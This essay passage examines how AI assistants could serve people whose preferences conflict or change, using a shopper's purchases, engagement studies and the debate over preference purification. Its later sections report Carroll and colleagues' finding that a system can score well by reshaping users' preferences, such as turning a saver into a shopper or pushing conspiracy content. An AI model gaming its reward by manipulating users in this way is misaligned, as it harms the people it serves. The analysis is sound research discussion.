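Shi and colleagues emphasise that talking to an AI makes people more likely to choose one later. The difference between 70.1 and 45.5 per cent is large, but most of it seems to come from people who talked to a stranger and then became less likely to choose an AI. They had found the stranger much less judgemental than they expected. The before-and-after comparison is rough, because the first choice was about a particular experience and the second about a future one.

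The assignment was not perfectly random, because the software moved people to the AI if it couldn't find them a human partner within three minutes, and a technical error disrupted some of the later assignments. The researchers also excluded more people from the human group, often because a partner had dropped out or sent too few messages.

A longer study, run with OpenAI, followed 981 people who talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. This time everybody used the AI, and the researchers randomly assigned the topic. Before and after, participants said whether they would choose an AI to discuss personal issues, and separately whether they would choose a person:

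| Daily topic | Would choose an AI | Would choose a person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything they liked | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Practice with a chatbot does not explain the change by itself, since people who discussed non-personal topics hardly shifted. Each standard-deviation increase in how often the AI validated participants' feelings was also associated with about double the odds that they chose the AI at the end. This is only a correlation, and people who were already opening up to the AI may have prompted more validation. But it fits the finding that agreeable answers make people want to come back.

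A system that learned from these choices would treat the shift as a sign that it was serving people better, which could be true. In the two experiments, people who talked to an AI found it more supportive than they had expected, so they may simply have corrected a mistaken belief. But they may also have begun to replace conversations that they would have valued more in the long run. Shi and colleagues asked about preferences and did not track whom people later turned to or whether they were better off. The final analysis of the 28-day study included fewer than half of those who enrolled, so it may overrepresent people who enjoyed talking to the AI.

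### When the choice is a good guide

Much of this evidence also partly supports trusting people's choices. Across all tweets, political or not, Milli and colleagues' participants slightly preferred those that Twitter's ranking had selected. About 42 per cent of Allcott and colleagues' participants did not want to change how much they used their phones. People who chose an AI listener and got one benefited more than people who chose an AI but were given a person, so their choice predicted reasonably well what would suit them.

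People can also overuse something and still be better off with it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that overusing social media costs about $20 billion a year in the United States, while estimates of a single platform's benefit to its users range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion. At p = 0.8, the user in the two-part model also gains from opening the app, even though nearly half her session is unwanted.

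Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement is nearly as good for users as maximising their benefit if none of the content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value. Suppose p is never above 0.05, every item's value is within 0.05 of 2, and the best possible feed has sessions of five items. Maximising engagement then lowers the user's benefit by at most about 0.6, from around 5. The condition about value matters even for someone with no impulsive part, because a long series of instructional videos may keep her watching longer than one short video that answers her question, and be worth less to her.

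Allcott and colleagues similarly distinguish addictive features from merely engaging ones. If people choosing in advance would want to limit their future use of a feature, the time they spend on it is a poor sign that they benefit. If the feature makes them want to allow themselves more time, longer use is a good sign. Courts may also need this distinction. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages.

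A platform can look for signs of which case it is in. Its content is probably becoming more moreish if sessions get longer while fewer people open the app, if many people leave as soon as they reach a break, or if more of them ask for breaks. Surveys also help, but they produce far less data than clicks, and a user who has no regretted minutes may just have stopped visiting.

Counting choices can miss how much people care, even when each choice is a good one. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models users who have no impulsive side and always pick the best option on offer. Popular items appeal moderately to everyone, while niche items delight a few people and disappoint the rest. If the fans of niche items are rare enough, a system that maximises engagement shows only popular items and never identifies those fans, because a click on something a user mildly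 likes counts as much as a click on something they love. Besbes and colleagues propose first offering each user one item of each kind and recording which they pick. For a platform that gives next week's engagement nearly as much weight as this week's, this lowers engagement by about 0.1 per cent and raises users' benefit by 53 per cent.

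## Which of a person's conflicting preferences should a system serve?

Suppose a woman has an AI assistant that pays her bills and does her shopping. On 1 March she plans to save 400 dollars of that month's pay. Two weeks later, sad after a quarrel with her sister, she tells the assistant to buy a coat for 150 dollars and a guitar for 250, from a shop that takes no returns. Her view of the purchases keeps changing:

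| When | Her state | The coat | The guitar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 March | Calm | Would rather save | Would rather save |
| 15 March | Sad | Wants it | Wants it |
| 22 March | Calm again | Regrets it | Regrets it |
| A year later | Calm | Never wears it | Is glad she bought it |

Even if an assistant could predict all of this, it couldn't determine what to do on 15 March, because her behaviour can't show which of these views is the mistake. Somebody has to decide how much each view should count.

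### Doing what she says now

The simplest answer is for the assistant to buy both. It is her money, and an assistant that refuses substitutes its designer's judgement for hers. Buying both also avoids having to decide whether she is less herself when she is sad, and in this case it gets her the guitar.

It also gets her the coat. The quarrel had nothing to do with coats, and sad people give up more money than others to be paid immediately. If the assistant always obeys the latest instruction, sellers also have a reason to reach her when she is sad.

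If the rule is that a person's latest instruction always wins, she cannot instruct an assistant to help her resist a temptation she expects. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later tells it to order fast food. Under this rule, the assistant would order the food, and her earlier instruction would have no effect.

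### What a calm plan can miss

The alternative is to hold the woman to her plan. She made it with the whole month in view and without the feeling that later led her to abandon it. She might even have paid for a commitment device. If the assistant held her to the plan, she would save 400 dollars and be spared the coat, but she would never get the guitar.

A cold state has its own blind spots. Projection bias makes people who are comfortable underestimate how much they will want relief from pain. Suppose a woman is planning how to give birth. Pain relief will be worth 10 to her when she is in pain and is worth nothing to her now, and its drawbacks count as 8. With an α of 0.4, she predicts that it will be worth

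0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6,

so she plans to refuse it. In labour she asks for it, and she is right by her own values. An assistant that held her to the plan would be enforcing a bad forecast.

Grief can also be informative. A man who had planned to work all summer may ask for leave after a friend's funeral because he has realised how rarely he sees his father. The funeral may have made him overestimate how likely his father is to die soon, but it may also have drawn his attention to something that had always mattered to him and he had ignored while he was busy.

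The case for listening to someone in a hot state is strongest when the state is part of what the decision is about. The woman in labour is deciding whether to relieve the pain she is feeling. The shopper's sadness is weaker evidence of what she wants because it is incidental to her purchase. It may have reminded her that she used to play music, which her budget left no room for. But in the experiments described earlier, sadness also raised what people would give up for highlighter pens, so her choice while sad doesn't reliably show that she values a guitar more than a coat.

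### Wanting to want something else

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished ordinary desires from *second-order* desires, which are desires about one's own desires. An addict may want a drug and also want the craving not to move him to act. Another may be happy to have the craving. They may take the same drug at the same time, but only the first acts against a desire he identifies with.

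On this approach, the assistant should serve whichever desire the woman wants to act on. If she dislikes being someone who shops when she is sad, it should hold her to the plan. If she thinks sadness sometimes makes her honest about what she misses, it should buy the guitar. This treats her as an authority on her own feelings and doesn't assume that calm people are always right.

But she is also in some state when she reflects. On 22 March she disowns both purchases, and a year later she disowns only one. If the assistant asks which of these reflections she endorses, she will answer from yet another state, and that answer may change too.

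Reflection can also reveal a conflict without showing how to resolve it. In Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, there is a good example from the statistician Leonard Savage, who helped to found modern decision theory. He considered two choices between gambles, one between Gambles 1 and 2 and the other between Gambles 3 and 4. A draw from 100 numbered tickets can represent them all:

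| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Savage at first preferred gamble 1 to gamble 2 and gamble 4 to gamble 3. Laying out the gambles like this persuaded him that he was being inconsistent. Within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble he takes, and the two pairs are identical on the other tickets. Someone who prefers 1 should therefore prefer 3, and someone who prefers 2 should prefer 4. Expected utility theory allows either combination, so it doesn't settle which preference to change. Likewise, the woman may realize that her plan and her purchases don't fit a single ranking and still not know which to give up.

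### Counting only the choices that agree

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more cautious criterion in 2009. As Infante and colleagues describe it, the planner separates the options from the *ancillary conditions*, which are features of the situation that may affect a choice but, in the planner's view, have no bearing on which option is better. The planner respects a preference between two options only if it stays the same when the ancillary conditions change.

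Suppose the woman has 250 dollars to spend or save, prefers the guitar to the coat in either mood, and would buy either when sad:

| Pair | Her choice when calm | Her choice when sad | What the criterion supports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guitar or coat | Guitar | Guitar | Guitar |
| Saving or guitar | Saving | Guitar | Neither |
| Saving or coat | Saving | Coat | Neither |

The assistant can now recommend the guitar if she buys one thing, but it still can't determine whether she should buy anything. Bernheim and Rangel accept that the planner will face some ambiguity. They suggest reducing it by discarding choices made under "suspect" conditions, which impair a person's ability to take in information, think it through or carry out her intentions.

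If sadness counts as suspect, only her calm choices are left, and the criterion becomes a rule for enforcing her plan. If sadness doesn't count as suspect, the assistant still has no answer. If her sadness is part of the outcome, as thirst was for the runner, it isn't an ancillary condition, and she has made different choices about different things. The planner therefore has to settle most of the original question before using the criterion. Her gladness a year later doesn't count in any of these cases, because it is a judgement and not a choice.

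### Is there a consistent person inside?

Many behavioural economists hope to work out what someone would have chosen without any errors. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, for instance, want policies that make people better off by their own standards. They describe bad decisions as those a person would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues, following the philosopher Daniel Hausman, call this approach *preference purification*.

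Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed one version, which uses a formula, for a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient using only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. The doctor estimates how far the patient exaggerates small probabilities and potential losses, then calculates what the patient would prefer without either bias. An assistant could do something similar for the shopper. Suppose the guitar is worth 10 to her now and the savings will be worth 12 later. Her β of 0.7 reduces the savings to 8.4, so she buys the guitar. With β corrected to 1, the savings count as 12, so the assistant saves the money.

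Infante and colleagues object that purification assumes an *inner rational agent*, as if a person with consistent preferences were trapped in a shell of faulty psychology. They argue that the method works only if people have a hidden capacity to form consistent preferences, and that nobody has shown they do. They don't claim that any economist literally believes in the inner agent.

They test the idea by imagining Joe, an ordinary man who chooses cake when it is at the front of a cafeteria counter and fruit when the fruit is at the front. They then give him perfect attention, information, intelligence and self-control, but leave his feelings unchanged. This improved Joe knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would bring and what it would do to his health, but he may still have no fact or rule that determines how to weigh one against the other. If so, he makes no mistake in reasoning when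 he follows his inclination and takes whatever is at the front. Self-control doesn't help him choose, because it only lets him carry out a decision once he has made it.

Infante and colleagues set out their case more briefly in a reply to Hausman, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016). They first argue that hidden preferences explain nothing. Joe's choices are already explained if prominent food gets more attention and attention affects how people weigh pleasure against health. Calling one pattern of attention correct adds nothing. They also complain that economists define errors as departures from correct reasoning without saying what correct reasoning is or how it would produce consistent preferences. Finally, even correct reasoning may leave two options unranked, so a choice that varies with the setting is not necessarily a mistake.

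Hausman, who defends a limited use of purification, answered that one can sometimes tell what matters most to a person without assuming an inner agent. If Joe generally cares about his health and deeply regrets his sugar binges, that is good evidence that he would be better off with the fruit. Infante and colleagues reply that Joe could regret eating either one. He regrets the cake when he is in front of the mirror, but if he had brought too little money to the cafeteria and had to settle for fruit, he might have regretted that just as sincerely. He values health, small pleasures and spontaneity, and how he balances them depends on where he is when he thinks about it.

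The woman with the guitar supports their point, since her regret after a week was itself temporary. An assistant that treated her feelings after a week as her true view would have been wrong about one of her two purchases. Still, Hausman's argument has some force for the coat, which she regretted after a week and had no use for after a year. Agreement between several calm judgements is better evidence than any one of them, even if it doesn't prove that a hidden ranking exists.

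Another reply, *The Econ within or the Econ above*, separates *procedural* rationality, which concerns how people reason, from *structural* rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together, and argues that purification needs only the structural kind. On that view, an economist can look for a consistent set of preferences that fits a person's attitudes, much as one fits a straight line to scattered points, without supposing that anything inside her produces those preferences. This may remove the inner agent, but more than one consistent set can fit well. The woman could become consistent by giving up the purchases or by planning to save less.

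Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are fairly uncontroversial, such as when households overpay for the same energy because the tariffs are complicated. If the same guitar costs 200 dollars in the next shop, the assistant can buy it there without deciding which of the woman's moods to trust.

### Giving her more options

Sugden, one of the three economists behind this objection, has argued in other work that economists should stop trying to identify what people really prefer and instead ask whether people have the opportunity to get whatever they turn out to want and are willing to pay for. On this view, the assistant would make both saving and shopping easy for the woman and let her choose between them.

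This avoids ranking her moods, and it sometimes leads to better solutions than a ranking would. For example, an assistant could look for a shop that accepts returns, so that buying the coat on 15 March wouldn't be final. A two-week return period would have let her return the coat, although she would probably have returned the guitar too.

The aim of widening a person's opportunities is less helpful when she wants fewer options. A savings account that locks her money away gives her one more option on 1 March and takes several away on 15 March, so whether it widens her opportunities depends on the date considered. An assistant also has to put something at the top of the screen, just as a cafeteria has to put something at the front of the counter. If the placement affects what she chooses, the assistant isn't neutral even when it offers her every option.

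### When the assistant changes what she wants

So far the assistant has not affected the woman's moods or tastes. Carroll and colleagues study what happens when a system does. The usual model of a learning system scores every action with one fixed reward function, but theirs uses R_θ(s, a, s′), where a is the action, s and s′ are the situations before and after it, and θ is the person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ as well as the situation, so a system can score well by changing the preferences that produce its score.

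Suppose the assistant can promote shopping each month or leave the woman alone. While she is a saver, a month of promotion is worth −10 to her. It also turns her into a keen shopper for the following month, and to a keen shopper promotion is worth 10. Being left alone is always worth 0, and after a month of it she is a saver again. If the assistant promotes shopping for a year, and she rates each month as she feels at the time, the total is

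−10 + 11 × 10 = 100.

Leaving her alone scores 0. The promotion's total score reaches 0 after two months and is positive from the third, although a saver would rate the whole year at −120. The example has the same structure as one by Carroll and colleagues, in which a system turns a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist who then enjoys conspiracy theories.

They compare eight rules for whose ranking should count, and find a case in which each goes wrong:

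| Whose ranking scores the system | Where it fails |
| --- | --- |
| The person's at each moment | It pays to turn a saver into a shopper |
| The person's at the end | The same, and the first month's objection no longer counts |
| The person's at the start | Someone who starts as a keen shopper gets promotions for ever, even if she loses interest |
| Those she would have had without the system | The system pushes Derek into a life he will hate |
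| The person's at each moment, but the system may not alter how her ranking develops | It may be able to do almost nothing, and can't help her change for the better |
| The person's at the next step only | It pays to show clickbait, which pleases her once and then loses her trust |
| One ranking that the designers consider correct | They may choose the wrong one, and even the right one can lead to a case like Derek's |
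| All of them: none may fare worse than if the system did nothing | Often the only permitted action is to do nothing |

Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's one great ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he becomes a poet, he dislikes the life. If the assistant serves his original preferences, its best plan is to make him a poet and keep him one, however miserable he is. So a system that ignores changes in someone's preferences can still cause those changes.

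The last rule is the most cautious. For the saver, any promotion is worse than none, so the assistant may never promote shopping, however much she might enjoy it later. That seems right for shopping, but the rule would also forbid the assistant from encouraging her to practise the guitar if the numbers were the same. The first month would be worth −10 because her fingers hurt, and each later month would be worth 10 because she had come to enjoy it. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics can describe influence that people would welcome and influence that they would call manipulation. Distinguishing the two therefore requires something outside the model.

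Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem. A system that plans further ahead will take into account that clickbait drives people away. But Carroll and colleagues study a simple class of cases where a change in the person's preferences can't be undone. They prove that if the person's average rating is higher after the change, a system that counts each moment's rating will always score better by influencing the person, given a long enough period.

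These small invented examples show that each rule can fail, but not how often. They also assume that the system knows every ranking and how it will change, which should make the problem easier. Such changes are plausible, given that people who discussed personal matters with ChatGPT every day became more willing to choose an AI for those conversations. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it.

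### Setting limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that influence on people's preferences is unavoidable and often good, so designers should govern it instead of trying to prevent it. They distinguish passing wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and values. In their view, a system should try to improve a person's life, but only under five conditions. It should not set these layers of preference against each other for long, and it should lead to results that the person accepts when she looks back. It should also limit how much it changes her, avoid making her factual beliefs less accurate, and keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants.

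They express the limit on change by comparing the person's expected preferences at time t with those she would have had under some baseline, such as no assistant. If Δ(t) is the distance between the two, then

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ for every t,

where B and δ are limits that the designer sets. Suppose the distance is the change in the share of her pay that the woman would like to save. Without the assistant it would stay at 20 per cent, and with it the share drops to 18 per cent and stays there. The gap is 2 points a month. If B is 20, the assistant breaks the limit in the eleventh month, although nothing has changed since the first. A drop of 10 points that lasted only two months would be acceptable, provided δ was at least 10. The formula therefore penalises small lasting changes, including good ones, as heavily as large brief ones.

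The other conditions also have weaknesses. An assistant could reduce the conflict between the woman's wants and her commitments by persuading her to give up saving. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that whether she accepts the result depends on when she is asked. She would reject the guitar after a week but not after a year. Judging by final preferences also gave Carroll and colleagues' system the most freedom to manipulate people, so preventing manipulation depends heavily on the other limits.

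Kanwal and Tran's proposal is an untested sketch. They leave the limits and the baseline open, and admit that comparing outcomes with what would have happened without an assistant is a poor standard for someone whose preferences were already leading her into addiction or other harm. But their proposal requires designers to state which kinds of change they allow. It also avoids a rule that would leave a system unable to act because it could never make things worse by any of a person's rankings.

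### What a good assistant would do

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that preferences should be the target. They accept that a single score may be good enough for a narrow task such as buying groceries, where people can usually say how they weigh quality against cost. Over months or years, though, a person's preferences change. Some changes come from learning, and a system could allow for those by estimating what she would want if she were better informed. But when someone takes up an art or a new way of life and comes to value different things, her new preferences are not necessarily better informed than her old ones, or the old ones better informed than the new.

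Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a system should follow standards suited to its role, which for a general assistant means behaving as a good assistant would. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a user wants, or that what the user wants in one setting will carry over to another. When a choice is hard, it helps the user understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It respects the values behind the user's requests, lets those values develop without manipulation, and takes other people's interests into account. They argue that developers already work somewhat like this, because the people who rate a model's answers usually judge whether the answers are helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than whether they personally want them.

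On 15 March, such an assistant might remind the woman of her plan, ask whether she still wants the coat and the guitar, and buy them if she says yes. It might mention them separately, since she may have different reasons for wanting each. Many people would expect this from a tactful friend, and it doesn't require a complete theory of her preferences.

Difficult judgements remain. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that an assistant should let values change in "normatively acceptable" ways, but Carroll and colleagues could not find a distinction between acceptable and unacceptable changes in the mathematics. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest that an assistant might dissuade someone who wants to hurt another person out of anger from acting against her better nature. That seems right, but it gives one of her states more authority than another. They do not claim to have settled the standards, and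 think that society should agree on them.

Any shared standard will suit some people badly. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that models should learn what each person wants. If 60 per cent of raters prefer direct answers and 40 per cent prefer careful qualifications, a model trained on the combined ratings will be direct with everyone. One shopper may welcome a reminder of her budget, while another finds it insulting. Gârbacea reports that personalised models did 15 to 30 per cent better than others on language tasks designed to test personalisation. She accepts that personalisation could trap people in their existing views or make them easier to manipulate, and she would keep the same safety limits for everyone.

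She objects mainly to averaging across people, so the two positions are closer than they look. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also want an assistant to learn each user's preferences, but they treat that as separate from learning how to help. The assistant could learn from the woman whether she likes reminders, while the standards of its role would stop it from exploiting her sadness to sell her things.

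Learning the woman's preferences is harder when they conflict. Gârbacea says the main challenge for systems that keep adapting is separating stable signals from passing noise. If the assistant had treated everything she asked for when sad as noise, it would never have bought the guitar. It could let her decide how to treat such requests, but on 1 March she would probably tell it to ignore them, and a year later she might tell it to follow them.
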